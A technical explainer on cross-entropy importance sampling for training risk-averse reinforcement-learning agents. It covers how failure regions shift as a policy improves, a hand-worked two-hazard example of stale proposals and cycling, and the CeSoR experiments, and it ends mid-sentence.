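# Tracking failure regions that shift as a learning policy improves

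## How training on sampled hazards works and why its target moves

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent controls something such as a simulated car. An episode is one run from a starting point to its end, and the episode's return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Training changes the policy to increase returns.

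Some failures are so rare that the agent gets almost no practice at avoiding them. Engineers can make dangerous situations more common in training than in normal use, either by choosing the conditions themselves or by leaving the choice to a second learner, the sampler, which searches for situations where the agent does badly. This search is fairly well understood when the agent doesn't change. But training is meant to improve the agent, and as it improves, the failures that the sampler found disappear and others start to matter more. A sampler that doesn't adapt keeps choosing situations where an earlier version of the agent did badly.

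If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes and trains on batches of 400, the size used in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), only about one policy update in 25 will include a failure. Even measuring the failure rate takes many episodes. The relative error of a plain count over $N$ episodes is roughly $1/\sqrt{N\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the failure probability, so estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 1% takes about 100 million episodes. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) gives the formula and a figure of 10 billion episodes for a one-in-a-million event.

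Training is harder for a related reason. Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise the average return, and the trainer has to estimate it from the batch. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compared the usual estimate, which uses all the data, with one that uses only the rare safety-critical events. If ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and single gradients are about as large in ordinary events as in critical ones, the variance of the usual estimate is at least $1/\ell$ times that of the other, a factor of 10,000 here. Those are strong assumptions, and Liu and Feng expect the second to hold mainly early in training. They also point out, without relying on either assumption, that a safer agent meets fewer dangerous events, so each improvement leaves fewer of them to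 learn from for the next.

### Contexts, proposals and weights

A context is the set of conditions that the trainer can choose for a training episode. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose context might be the weather and the traffic density. It could also be the hour at which the drive begins. The original distribution, $p(c)$, describes how often each context $c$ occurs in the environment where the agent will work. If the car will drive equally often at every hour, $p$ is uniform over the 24 hours. During training, the sampler instead draws contexts from an altered distribution called the proposal, $q(c)$, which might give more weight to the hours when the car tends to crash.

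Training on the proposal alone would give the agent a false idea of how common those hours are. The importance weight corrects for this:

$$w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

If the proposal makes drives between two and three in the morning four times as common as they really are, each such drive gets a weight of one quarter. A weighted average over draws from $q$ then has the same expected value as a plain average over draws from $p$, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every context that can contribute to the average. If $q$ never draws fog, for example, no weighting can recover fog's contribution. This condition becomes important once the agent starts to change.

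Engineers who care about bad outcomes often replace the mean return by the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le t_\alpha\right]$$

Here $t_\alpha$ is the return that cuts off the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of returns. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a driving agent's CVaR is its mean return over the worst 1% of drives. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case.

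The failure region is the set of contexts in which the current policy is likely to fail. Wet roads after dark might be in the failure region of a car that brakes too late, but not in that of a more cautious car.

### The cross-entropy method on a fixed system

A sampler needs a rule for finding a good proposal without knowing in advance where the failures are. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s for estimating the probabilities of rare events, is one such rule. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe it for problems where the rare events have high scores, and keep the top 1% to 10% of each batch. Greenberg and colleagues turn it round for agents, where low returns are the interesting ones, and usually keep the worst 20%. For a fixed policy and a proposal $q_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$,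 it goes like this:

1. Draw $N$ contexts from the current proposal. In the first round this is the original distribution.
2. Run the policy in each context and record the return $R_i$.
3. Find the return $t$ that cuts off the worst share $\beta$ of the batch, and keep the episodes at or below it. Once $t$ would fall below the level that defines the rare event, use that level instead.
4. Give each kept context $c_i$ its importance weight, $w_i = p(c_i)/q_\phi(c_i)$.
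5. Refit the proposal to the kept contexts, and start again.

The refit chooses the parameters that make the kept contexts as probable as possible, each counted by its weight:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\phi'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[R_i \le t] \, \log q_{\phi'}(c_i)$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a kept episode and 0 for the rest. For many families of distributions nobody has to run an optimiser to solve this. If the proposal is Gaussian, the new mean and variance are simply the weighted mean and variance of the kept contexts, with $K$ for the kept set:

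$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i \in K} w_i}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} w_i (c_i - \mu_{\text{new}})^2}{\sum_{i \in K} w_i}$$

For a context with a few discrete values, such as dry, wet and icy, the new probability of "icy" is the icy share of the total kept weight.

The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the rare event. A single draw from it would be enough to estimate the event's probability exactly, but it can't be written down beforehand because it contains that probability. The method therefore chooses the member of the family $q_\phi$ closest to the ideal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. De Boer and colleagues also call this divergence cross-entropy, which gives the method its name. Minimising it leads to the refit formula. The weights matter because the draws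 come from a proposal that already favours the rare event. Without them, each refit would add to the bias of the previous one.

Step 3 works in stages because most first batches would contain no true failures. If the sampler were refitted only to true failures from the start, the sum in the refit formula would then be zero whatever the parameters. De Boer and colleagues, for example, estimated how often the shortest route across a network of five links with random lengths would be longer than 2. Keeping the top tenth of 1,000 draws at each stage, they raised the threshold from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A last sample of 100,000 weighted draws gave a probability of about 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws to reach similar accuracy.

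Greenberg and colleagues also tested their sampler on an even simpler problem with no agent. The context is a number between 0 and 1, originally drawn uniformly, and the return equals the context, so low numbers are bad. The target is the worst 10%, which is the uniform distribution from 0 to 0.1, with a mean of 0.05. The sampler used a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1, with one adjustable parameter that set the mean. Each round, it drew 1,000 numbers, including a fixed share of 200 reference samples from the original distribution, and refitted to the lowest half. The sample mean reached 0.05 within two rounds and stayed near it for the rest of the ten rounds.

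This result is good for speed but weaker for coverage. Greenberg and colleagues point out that no Beta distribution can equal the target, because every Beta distribution spreads over the whole interval. The member of their family with mean 0.05 puts about 86% of its draws below 0.1, but more than half fall below 0.001, where the target puts 1%. So a sampler can match the average severity of the tail and still draw repeatedly from a small part of it.

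Sampling is harder when the context has many dimensions, as a driving context would if it included every move of another car. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) lists two known weaknesses of the method. It throws away most of its samples, and in high dimensions its Gaussian proposals collapse onto a thin shell and become numerically unstable. Kroese and colleagues tested the standard method on a problem with 80 independent yes-or-no variables, using 50,000 draws to fit the proposal and another 50,000 for the estimate. It typically gave an estimate of about $3 \times 10^{-28}$, when the true probability was near $8.1 \times 10^{-28}$.

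People still use the method, including on new kinds of systems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three fixed language models that almost never fail at school arithmetic. Word problems were turned into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and each way of filling in a template was a context. Failures clustered heavily. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's errors involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. The learned proposal cut the queries needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156, but this was by far the best case. Under the same sampling setting, with the largest number of majority votes per answer, 12 of the 17 pairings of model and template saved less than sevenfold, and one saved nothing.

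Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could also train the model on the inputs the proposal picks out, to repair the failures. Once this training begins, the system is no longer constant.

### What changes when the policy changes

Write $f_\theta(c)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ fails in context $c$. In these terms, the ideal proposal that Kim and colleagues use is

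$$q^*_\theta(c) = \frac{p(c)\, f_\theta(c)}{\mu_\theta}, \qquad \mu_\theta = \sum_c p(c)\, f_\theta(c)$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the policy's overall failure rate. They call this the proposal with the least variance. Strictly, that holds only if the context settles whether the episode fails; where chance also plays a part, the least-variance proposal uses the square root of $f_\theta(c)$. For training, the plain product has a more direct meaning. It is the distribution of contexts among the episodes that fail, so an agent that trains on it practises its failures in the proportions in which it would really commit them.

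The policy's parameters appear in this formula and the sampler does not control them. Suppose one training step changes $\theta$ to $\theta'$. For any context where the old policy could fail, the ideal proposal changes by the factor

$$\frac{q^*_{\theta'}(c)}{q^*_\theta(c)} = \frac{f_{\theta'}(c)}{f_\theta(c)} \cdot \frac{\mu_\theta}{\mu_{\theta'}}$$

The original distribution cancels out, so the target can move even if the roads and the weather stay the same. It would stay fixed only if the update scaled the failure probability by the same factor in every context, and there is no reason to expect training on selected hazards to do that. Because of the second fraction, a context can also need more practice even though the agent has not got worse at it. If the overall failure rate falls while the failure probability in fog stays the same, fog makes up a larger share of the remaining failures.

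CVaR training has a slightly different form of the same problem. "Failure" means a return in the worst fraction $\alpha$, and the cut-off $t_\alpha$ depends on the policy. As returns improve, the cut-off rises, and episodes that used to count as acceptable enter the tail. The tail is never empty, because there is always a worst 1%. Greenberg and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that, for a policy that has to adapt to many tasks, the set of worst tasks changes during learning although the probability of each task does not.

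It helps to keep apart three things that can happen to a failure region, because they call for different behaviour from the sampler.

A failure region can empty as the agent learns to handle a hazard or stay away from it, so that $f_\theta$ falls to nearly zero there. In a maze that Greenberg and colleagues used, the agent learned to avoid a path where a guard sometimes demanded payment, after which the guard's price made no difference to its return. An empty region can cause problems for some samplers. In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, a batch without failures leaves the proposal unchanged and the search continues. That is sensible for a fixed model, whose failures must still be somewhere, but with a learning agent it could keep the search indefinitely in a region where no failures remain. A rule that always keeps the worst share $\beta$ of episodes avoids this problem, though it may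 refit the proposal to episodes without failures.

A different hazard can become the largest one remaining. For example, a car may crash mostly when the driver ahead brakes hard, and sometimes when that driver changes lane. Once the car has learned to keep its distance, lane changes account for most of its crashes, even if it handles them exactly as well as before. The sampler has to detect this shift from lane-change episodes, which its own proposal has made rare. When it does draw one, the importance weight is large, so a single unlucky episode can skew the whole refit towards it.

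A mastered hazard can also come back through forgetting, which is a rise in failures on contexts that the agent had mastered and no longer practises. Forgetting can happen because one set of network parameters serves all contexts, so an update that helps with lane changes may undo part of what the agent learned about braking. $f_\theta$ then rises again in a region that the sampler had good reason to leave. Greenberg and colleagues discuss such a return in the maze only as a possibility. They argue that if the agent went back to the guarded path, the sampler would learn to concentrate on costly guards again.

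A proposal is stale if it was fitted to the failures of an earlier policy. Every proposal becomes a little stale as the agent trains on it, so what matters is how much the failure region has changed since the last refit. Importance weights don't fix staleness because they only correct for the difference between $q$ and $p$. They can be correct even when nearly all the episodes drawn from a stale proposal contain hazards that the agent has already mastered.

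The obvious response to a moving target is to keep refitting the sampler. Joint updating does this by changing the sampler and the policy in the same training run, each in response to the other. Greenberg and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method to a changing policy by refitting the proposal and taking one policy step in every round. They note that if the policy learns slowly enough compared with the proposal, the target is effectively still, and an older proof of convergence applies. Whether a training run meets that condition depends on how far each policy step moves the failures, and even a small change in the parameters can make an agent switch from one route to another.

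If neither the sampler nor the policy settles, the two may cycle, repeatedly returning to hazards they had left. For example, the sampler concentrates on braking until the agent masters it, then moves to lane changes. The agent then forgets how to brake, the sampler returns to braking, and the agent gets worse at lane changes. The average failure rate can look steady throughout, because performance on one hazard worsens while performance on the other improves. To distinguish cycling from a single episode of forgetting, an experimenter would have to track the failure rate on each hazard separately, including those the sampler has left, for long enough to see the same losses and recoveries repeat.

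## A two-hazard example worked by hand

An invented case with two hazards is enough to show how much harm a stale proposal does and when the sampler and the policy start cycling. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in 1% of episodes (hazard A) and changes lane abruptly in another 1% (hazard B). The remaining 98% are harmless. At the start, the agent crashes in 90% of the episodes with A and 10% of those with B.

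### The cost of a stale proposal

The ideal proposal draws contexts in the proportions in which the agent fails on them, so harmless episodes get nothing and A gets

$$q^*(A) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

with the other 10% going to B. A thousand episodes drawn this way contain about 820 crashes. A thousand from the original distribution would contain ten.

Training then cuts the failure probability on A from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves B at 0.1. The same formula now gives A one eleventh of the proposal, about 9%, and B about 91%. Lane changes (B) now account for about nine tenths of the agent's failures, up from one tenth.

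If the sampler keeps the old proposal, the next 1,000 episodes contain 900 with A, which produce 9 crashes, and 100 with B, which produce 10, for a total of 19. The refreshed proposal yields about 92. The old proposal is still far better than sampling from the original distribution, which would now yield about one crash per 1,000 episodes, but it uses 900 episodes on a hazard that the agent already survives 99% of the time.

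These figures depend on what "ideal" means. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derived two other answers for testing a finished agent. A tester who wants to see a failure as soon as possible should keep repeating the context with the highest failure probability. For the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate, the square root of the failure probability takes its place in the formula, which spreads the draws more evenly. Applied to the example, the three rules give:

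| Rule for the proposal | Share of A before training | Share of A after training | Crashes per 1,000 episodes, stale proposal | Crashes per 1,000 episodes, refreshed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to failures | 90% | 9% | 19 | 92 |
| Most precise estimate | 75% | 24% | 33 | 78 |
| Soonest failure | 100% | 0% | 10 | 100 |

A more concentrated proposal finds more crashes while it matches the current failure region, but fewer once the region has moved. A trainer who expects the region to move quickly therefore has a reason to spread the draws more widely than the ideal formula would.

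### Finding B again through reference samples

The example so far has used the exact failure probabilities. A real sampler has to estimate them from a batch of episodes. In a first batch of 400 episodes from the original distribution, the agent crashes on average 3.6 times on A and 0.4 times on B. About two in three such batches contain no crash on B. If the sampler refits only to the crashes in such a batch, it gives B a probability of zero.

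In discussing the cross-entropy method as an optimiser, De Boer and colleagues warn that a probability which reaches 0 or 1 often stays there. They recommend smoothing, which mixes each new fit with the old proposal, and found that a weight of 0.4 to 0.9 on the new fit worked best. In the example, smoothing would only slow the loss of B, because B's share would still shrink by 40% to 90% with every batch that had no crash on B.

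Reference samples are a firmer safeguard, because their share of the batch never shrinks. Take the settings that Greenberg and colleagues used in most of their experiments, 80 reference samples in a batch of 400, and suppose that the other 320 draws have all collapsed onto A. Training has already brought A down to 0.01. The expected number of crashes on B in one batch is

$$80 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.08$$

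or one in every 12.5 batches, which is 5,000 episodes. The wait can be much longer than average, and there is a 9% chance of seeing none in 30 batches. Greenberg and colleagues argue that reference samples make any update of the sampler reversible, because the whole range of contexts stays in view. That is true in principle, but the time it takes grows in proportion to the rarity of the hazard. If B occurred in one episode in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the average wait would be 1,250 batches, and their maze and driving agents trained for only 250 and 500.

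Meanwhile, the sampler's results show no sign of a problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists batches without failures as a major difficulty for the cross-entropy method, but here only about one batch in 25 has no failures. The others contain an average of 3.2 crashes on A, so nearly every refit directs sampling back to A.

When a crash on B finally turns up, the switch is abrupt. It comes from a reference sample, so it has a weight of 1. Each crash on A comes from a proposal that makes A 100 times as common as it really is, so it has a weight of 0.01. The refit gives B a share of

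$$\frac{1}{1 + 3.2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.97$$

The new proposal is closer to the ideal 91% than the old one, but it is unstable because about nine in ten later batches will contain no crash on A. Refitting to one of those batches puts all the proposal's probability on B, and A becomes the hazard that only reference samples can find.

Limiting the weights makes the first jump smaller. Greenberg and colleagues kept their weights between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. With a floor of 0.2, the 3.2 crashes on A count for 0.64 in total, and B gets about 61%. But the next refits undo much of the benefit. Once both hazards have more than 5% of the proposal, their true weights are below 0.2, so the floor raises both to 0.2 and the refit no longer corrects for how often the sampler chose each hazard. If the policy did not change, B's share, calculated from average counts, would go from 61% to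 94% and then to 99%.

The example probably exaggerates the delay for samplers that keep the worst fifth of a batch, because they can learn from near misses. If lane changes tended to give low returns even without a crash, these samplers would keep most reference episodes with B, which occur on average 0.8 times per batch.

### When forgetting makes the alternation last

So far, the agent does not get worse at a hazard when it stops practicing it. Suppose now that it can forget, and that the policy update, unlike that of Greenberg and colleagues, uses no importance weights. In each training round, the sampler devotes all practice to the hazard with the higher measured failure probability. The round multiplies that probability by 0.1 and the other hazard's by 3, up to a maximum of 1.

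The table compares two samplers with the same starting point. One uses current measurements, and the other uses measurements taken at the start of the previous round.

| Round | Current measurements: practice | A | B | Worst | Old measurements: practice | A | B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | A | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
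| 2 | B | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 | A | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A | 0.027 | 0.09 | 0.09 | B | 0.027 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | B | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.081 | B | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| 5 | A | 0.0081 | 0.027 | 0.027 | B | 0.243 | 0.0009 | 0.243 |

A sampler that uses current measurements alternates between the two hazards, and the worst failure probability falls every round. If the sampler uses old measurements instead, it practises A one time too many, and B's failure probability rises back to 0.9. It later practises B one time too many, and after five rounds its worst failure probability is nine times that of the sampler with current measurements.

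Both runs still improve in the end, for a reason that is easy to see if we multiply the two failure probabilities together. Write $r$ for the effect of practice and $g$ for the effect of neglect. Whichever hazard the sampler chooses, one probability is multiplied by $r$ and the other by $g$, so

$$f_A f_B \;\to\; r g \, f_A f_B$$

in every round until one of them reaches 1. Here $rg = 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. The product starts at 0.09 and falls to 0.027, 0.0081 and so on in both halves of the table. A delay changes how unevenly the two hazards share that product, and this can make the worst one much worse for a while. But as long as the delay stays limited and $rg$ is below 1, both failure probabilities go to zero and the alternation dies out.

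If $rg$ is above 1, it doesn't. With a forgetting factor of 12, $rg$ is 1.2. The failure probabilities on A and B go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.09 and 1, then to 1 and 0.1, then to 0.1 and 1, and continue to swap for as long as training lasts. This happens even though the sampler's measurements are perfect and up to date. This is cycling, with the overall failure rate steady at about 1.1% while each hazard swings by a factor of ten. (At exactly $rg = 1$, the swings neither grow nor shrink.)

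More hazards make the condition harder to meet. If the agent practises one of $n$ hazards per round and partly forgets all the others, each hazard gets one round of practice and $n-1$ rounds of neglect every $n$ rounds, so $r g^{\,n-1}$ must stay below 1. With the milder factors of 0.1 and 3, this value is 0.3 for two hazards, 0.9 for three and 2.7 for four, so the same agent would settle down with three hazards but cycle with four.

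### What the model leaves out

The evidence is mixed on whether real agents forget fast enough to cycle. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars in sequence on four parking tasks that differed only in the angle of the space. One of their algorithms, PPO, discards its episodes after each update. Its performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.904 on average between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence, which is close to a total loss for a success rate. In the two-hazard model, an agent that loses everything it gained from practice has an $rg$ of at least 1.

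But the same experiments also show that forgetting depends heavily on giving a whole round to a single hazard. When Nolle and colleagues drew the task for each episode at random from all four, every algorithm reached success rates similar to those from training on one task alone, so the networks had room for all four skills. Another algorithm, SAC, which reuses old episodes from a store of one million steps, kept its skill at the first task well into the third. It began to lose that skill only after new data started to push the old episodes out. A proposal that still gives hazard A 9% of the draws might therefore prevent most of the forgetting that the model assumes. The parking experiments didn't test this, because their mixed training gave every task an equal share.

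Forgetting can also happen within a single task. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) reports interference between contexts within a single game, which is closer to a car facing two hazards on the same road. Forgetting also doesn't have to follow a steady factor. In *Trial without Error* (2017), researchers blocked an agent's catastrophic actions in the game Pong and recorded how often it attempted them. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability of such an action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The rate of attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that forgetting, rather than random choice of actions, was the cause.

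By contrast, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a new task left performance on earlier benchmarks almost unchanged, in tests with language models and simulated robots. That would put $g$ close to 1, where there is no risk of cycling between two hazards. Those benchmarks were unrelated to the new task, though, and one car's responses to two hazards may conflict more directly because they involve the same behaviour.

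The most important omission is transfer, where practice on one hazard changes skill at another. A car that learns to keep a longer distance because of hard braking will probably also handle lane changes better. Then $g$ is below 1, neglect does no harm, and even a badly stale proposal improves both hazards. Transfer and forgetting can also occur in the same agent. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), networks trained on puzzles with more and more boxes got worse at puzzles with few boxes, although training on the easier puzzles had helped them solve the harder ones. A single factor for neglect can't describe that, since practice on A may improve B while practice on B damages A.

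A trainer may not be able to predict these effects from how alike two hazards look. The parking tasks looked nearly identical, yet training on earlier ones raised PPO's performance on the next, before any practice on it, by only 0.058 over an untrained network. Graham (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a link between similarity and forgetting over a hundred trials and found no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a master's dissertation whose agent used a table of values instead of a neural network. Without a reliable predictor, a trainer would have to measure the effect of each hazard on the others directly.

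## A cross-entropy sampler in a maze, a driving game and a server problem

The two-hazard model assumed how fast an agent learns and forgets. CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk), which Greenberg and colleagues published in 2022, is a good first example of a sampler used with a real learning agent. It refits the proposal after every batch while the policy is still learning.

The ordinary cross-entropy method searches for the tail of a fixed distribution of returns. Here the returns depend on the policy, so CeSoR also re-estimates the cut-off for a bad return in every round.

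### One round of training

CeSoR works on top of any policy-gradient method for CVaR. With the standard settings, one round goes like this:

1. Draw 400 contexts, 80 from the original distribution (the reference samples) and 320 from the current proposal.
2. Run the current policy in each context and record the return. Reference episodes get a weight of 1. The others get the importance weight $p(c)/q(c)$, clipped to the range from 1/5 to 5.
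3. Estimate the return that cuts off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, using only the 80 reference episodes. Find the return that cuts off the worst 20% of the whole batch as well (this share is $\beta$), and keep the higher of the two cut-offs.
4. Refit the proposal to the contexts of all episodes at or below that cut-off, each counted by its weight.
5. Take one gradient step on the policy, using the weighted low-return episodes from both groups.

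Both updates use the same 400 episodes, so following the target costs no extra simulation.

The rule in step 3 ensures that each refit uses at least 80 episodes, even when the proposal is still far from the tail. Once more than a fifth of the batch has returns in the real tail, the cut-off from the reference episodes is the higher of the two, so the rule uses it. This stops the sampler from moving to ever more extreme contexts. The stopping point moves whenever the policy changes.

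The policy step follows this estimate of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat J_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat t_\alpha]\,(R_i-\hat t_\alpha)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}; s_{i,t})$$

Here $N = 400$ is the number of episodes, $\hat t_\alpha$ is the estimated cut-off, and $\pi_\theta(a;s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $R_i-\hat t_\alpha$ is negative when $R_i$ is below the cut-off, so the step makes the actions taken in the worst episodes less likely.

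The reference samples keep the whole context space in view, and Greenberg and colleagues found that in practice they also made the estimate of the cut-off more stable.

That estimate is still rough when $\alpha$ is small. The 80 reference episodes include an average of four from the true tail at $\alpha = 5\%$, but only 0.8 at 1%, the level in the driving experiment. At 1%, about 45% of batches have no reference episode from the true tail, and the estimated cut-off is close to the worst of the 80 returns. So the sampler and the policy both follow a noisy threshold, even when the policy is barely changing.

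### A hazard that stops mattering

In the Guarded Maze, the agent chooses between a short and a long path. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path passes through a zone where a guard stands in 20% of episodes and demands a payment, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points. The agent doesn't know in advance whether the guard is there. The sampler controls how often the guard appears and the average payment.

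The guard's penalty averages 6.4 points per crossing, and the short path still has the better mean return. But if an agent always crossed the guarded zone, its penalty in the worst 5% of episodes would average about 76 points. An agent that optimizes for the worst 5% should therefore take the long path.

The standard CVaR method never learned to do this because its policy update ignored every episode in which the agent took the long path, a problem unrelated to stale proposals. The agent took that path in up to half of the episodes in a training batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, which were the only ones the update used. In most rounds, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst episodes. These episodes all had a return of exactly −32, so the factor $R_i-\hat t_\alpha$ was zero in each of them and the gradient was zero.

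Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They proved that if a share $b$ of episodes, larger than $\alpha$, is stuck at the same lowest return, the probability that training escapes within $n$ steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$$

With a batch of 400, $\alpha = 5\%$ and a quarter of the episodes stuck, the bound is less than one in ten million, even over a million steps. A larger batch makes the bound smaller, because it reduces the chance that an unusual batch lets a good episode through.

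This is why CeSoR has a second component, the soft-risk schedule. The policy step starts with all the episodes, good and bad, and the share it uses falls steadily to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. In the maze, the share falls from 100% to 5% over the first 200 of the 250 rounds, while the sampler targets the worst 5% from the start.

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two components. With the sampler alone, the agent was as blind to success as one trained with the standard method. With the schedule alone, it saw the long path but preferred the short one. Only the agent trained with both components learned to take the long path.

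The sampler's behaviour in this experiment shows a simple case of a failure region emptying. At first the sampler made high payments more common. Once the agent had started to avoid the guarded zone, the sampler's proposal gradually returned to the original distribution.

The return to the original guard frequency follows from the refit and was not programmed separately. If the guard no longer affects the agent, the worst fifth of a batch is random with respect to the guard, so it contains guards as often as the proposal produces them. The importance weights then convert that frequency back to the original one. With exact weights, even a single refit would on average roughly restore the original frequencies, so the drift was probably gradual because the agent gave up the short path over many rounds.

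The maze is an easy test of tracking. The guard appears in a fifth of ordinary episodes, so about 16 of the 80 reference samples in every batch include one. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the guard stopped mattering only when learning was essentially complete, so there was little left to track by then. No second hazard replaced the guard, and the sampler did not have to return to a hazard it had left.

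### A tail that keeps changing

The Driving Game is a harder test. The agent has to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds, as closely as possible without colliding. It sees the lead car with a delay of 0.7 seconds and chooses an action every half second. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly drives straight (35%), accelerates (30%), slows down (24.8%), changes lane (10%) or brakes hard (0.2%). The sampler controls these five probabilities, and the target is the worst 1% of drives.

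With 20 leader actions per drive, about 88% of drives contain a lane change, but only 3.9% contain an emergency brake. A batch has about three reference episodes with an emergency brake. This is far fewer than the 16 guards in the maze, but most batches still include at least one such episode.

Greenberg and colleagues gradually lengthened the drives during training, starting at six seconds to make the early stage easier. A six-second drive has only four leader actions and a 0.8% chance of an emergency brake, so emergency brakes can't account for all of the worst 1% of such drives, though they can in full-length drives. Lengthening the drives would therefore have moved the sampler's target even if the policy had stayed fixed.

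The sampler handled both changes. It made turns and emergency brakes more common, and the mean return of the training episodes came to match the mean return over the worst 1% of ordinary drives. Unlike in the maze, the leader's behaviour stayed relevant, because a following car always has to react to the car ahead.

The final agent's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. It kept a greater distance than an agent trained for the mean return and avoided that agent's rare accidents. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy and did worse, even on CVaR, than the agent trained for the mean return.

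These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much tracking contributed, because the 28% is for the whole method, including the soft-risk schedule. A match in mean return is also weak evidence of coverage. In the earlier test with Beta distributions, the sampler reached the right mean while drawing most of its samples from a small part of the tail.

The proposal for the driving game is also simple. It uses one probability for each kind of action across all 20 actions of a drive, so it can make braking more common but can't favour, for example, an emergency brake right after a lane change. If the agent's remaining failures depended on that order, the sampler could reach them only by making both actions more frequent throughout the drive.

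Greenberg and colleagues tested each agent every ten rounds and kept the version with the best validation score. This is a sensible way to get a good agent, but it also means that readers can't tell from the final score whether the agent got worse later in training, which makes forgetting or cycling harder to detect. An agent that mastered braking, forgot it and learned it again would still be scored on its best version.

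### A poorly parameterised proposal

In the server problem, an agent decides how many servers to run for a stream of user requests. Each extra server adds to the cost, but users have to wait if there are too few. Requests arrive at a constant average rate, except during rare events that cause sudden peaks. The sampler can change how often these events occur.

Greenberg and colleagues call their parameterisation of the proposal in this problem poor, but the CeSoR agent still did well. It ran five servers by default and added more when a peak came. The standard CVaR method ran eight all the time, and the agent trained for the mean ran four by default, which left it more exposed to peaks. CeSoR had a clearly better CVaR than the baselines and lost less mean performance than the standard CVaR method did. Greenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that CeSoR is robust to a poorly chosen family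 of proposals. That seems fair, but it also means that a good final policy doesn't prove that the sampler tracked its target, since the soft-risk schedule may explain much of the result.

### What the convergence results require

There are two separate convergence claims behind CeSoR, one for the sampler and one for the policy.

The claim about the sampler assumes that the policy learns more slowly than the proposal. The target is then effectively fixed, and the proposal converges to the member of its family closest to the tail. CeSoR doesn't enforce this condition, since it makes one refit and one policy step in every round. But the condition may well hold for much of training, because a refit can move the proposal a long way at once, whereas a gradient step is usually small. Even then, the closest member of the family may not be close to the tail, especially with a poor parameterisation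 like the one in the server problem.

The claim about the policy requires less of the sampler. The standard CVaR method converges under certain regularity conditions, and Greenberg and colleagues show that CeSoR keeps this guarantee when built on that method. The policy step uses a constant share $\alpha$ in the last fifth of training, partly to keep the objective fixed. The proposal can be out of date as long as it covers every context that matters and the importance weights are exact.

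With exact weights and full coverage, a stale proposal makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its expected direction, so the agent still trains for the right objective. If the cut-off is known and the proposal matches the tail perfectly, the variance of the gradient estimate falls to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its usual value, at least a hundredfold reduction when $\alpha$ is 1%. A stale proposal loses much of that gain and can be worse than using no sampler, because a few episodes with very large weights may dominate a batch.

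Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the maze, the standard method had stopped improving too, because its gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues note that earlier analyses often avoided such cases by assuming continuous rewards, which rules out large groups of episodes with identical returns.

The main gap between the theory and the experiments is clipping, which makes the weights inexact. Suppose a stale proposal has made some hazard 20 times rarer than it really is. Its correct weight is 20, but clipping reduces it to 5. With one fifth of the batch coming from the original distribution, the hazard counts in the gradient for

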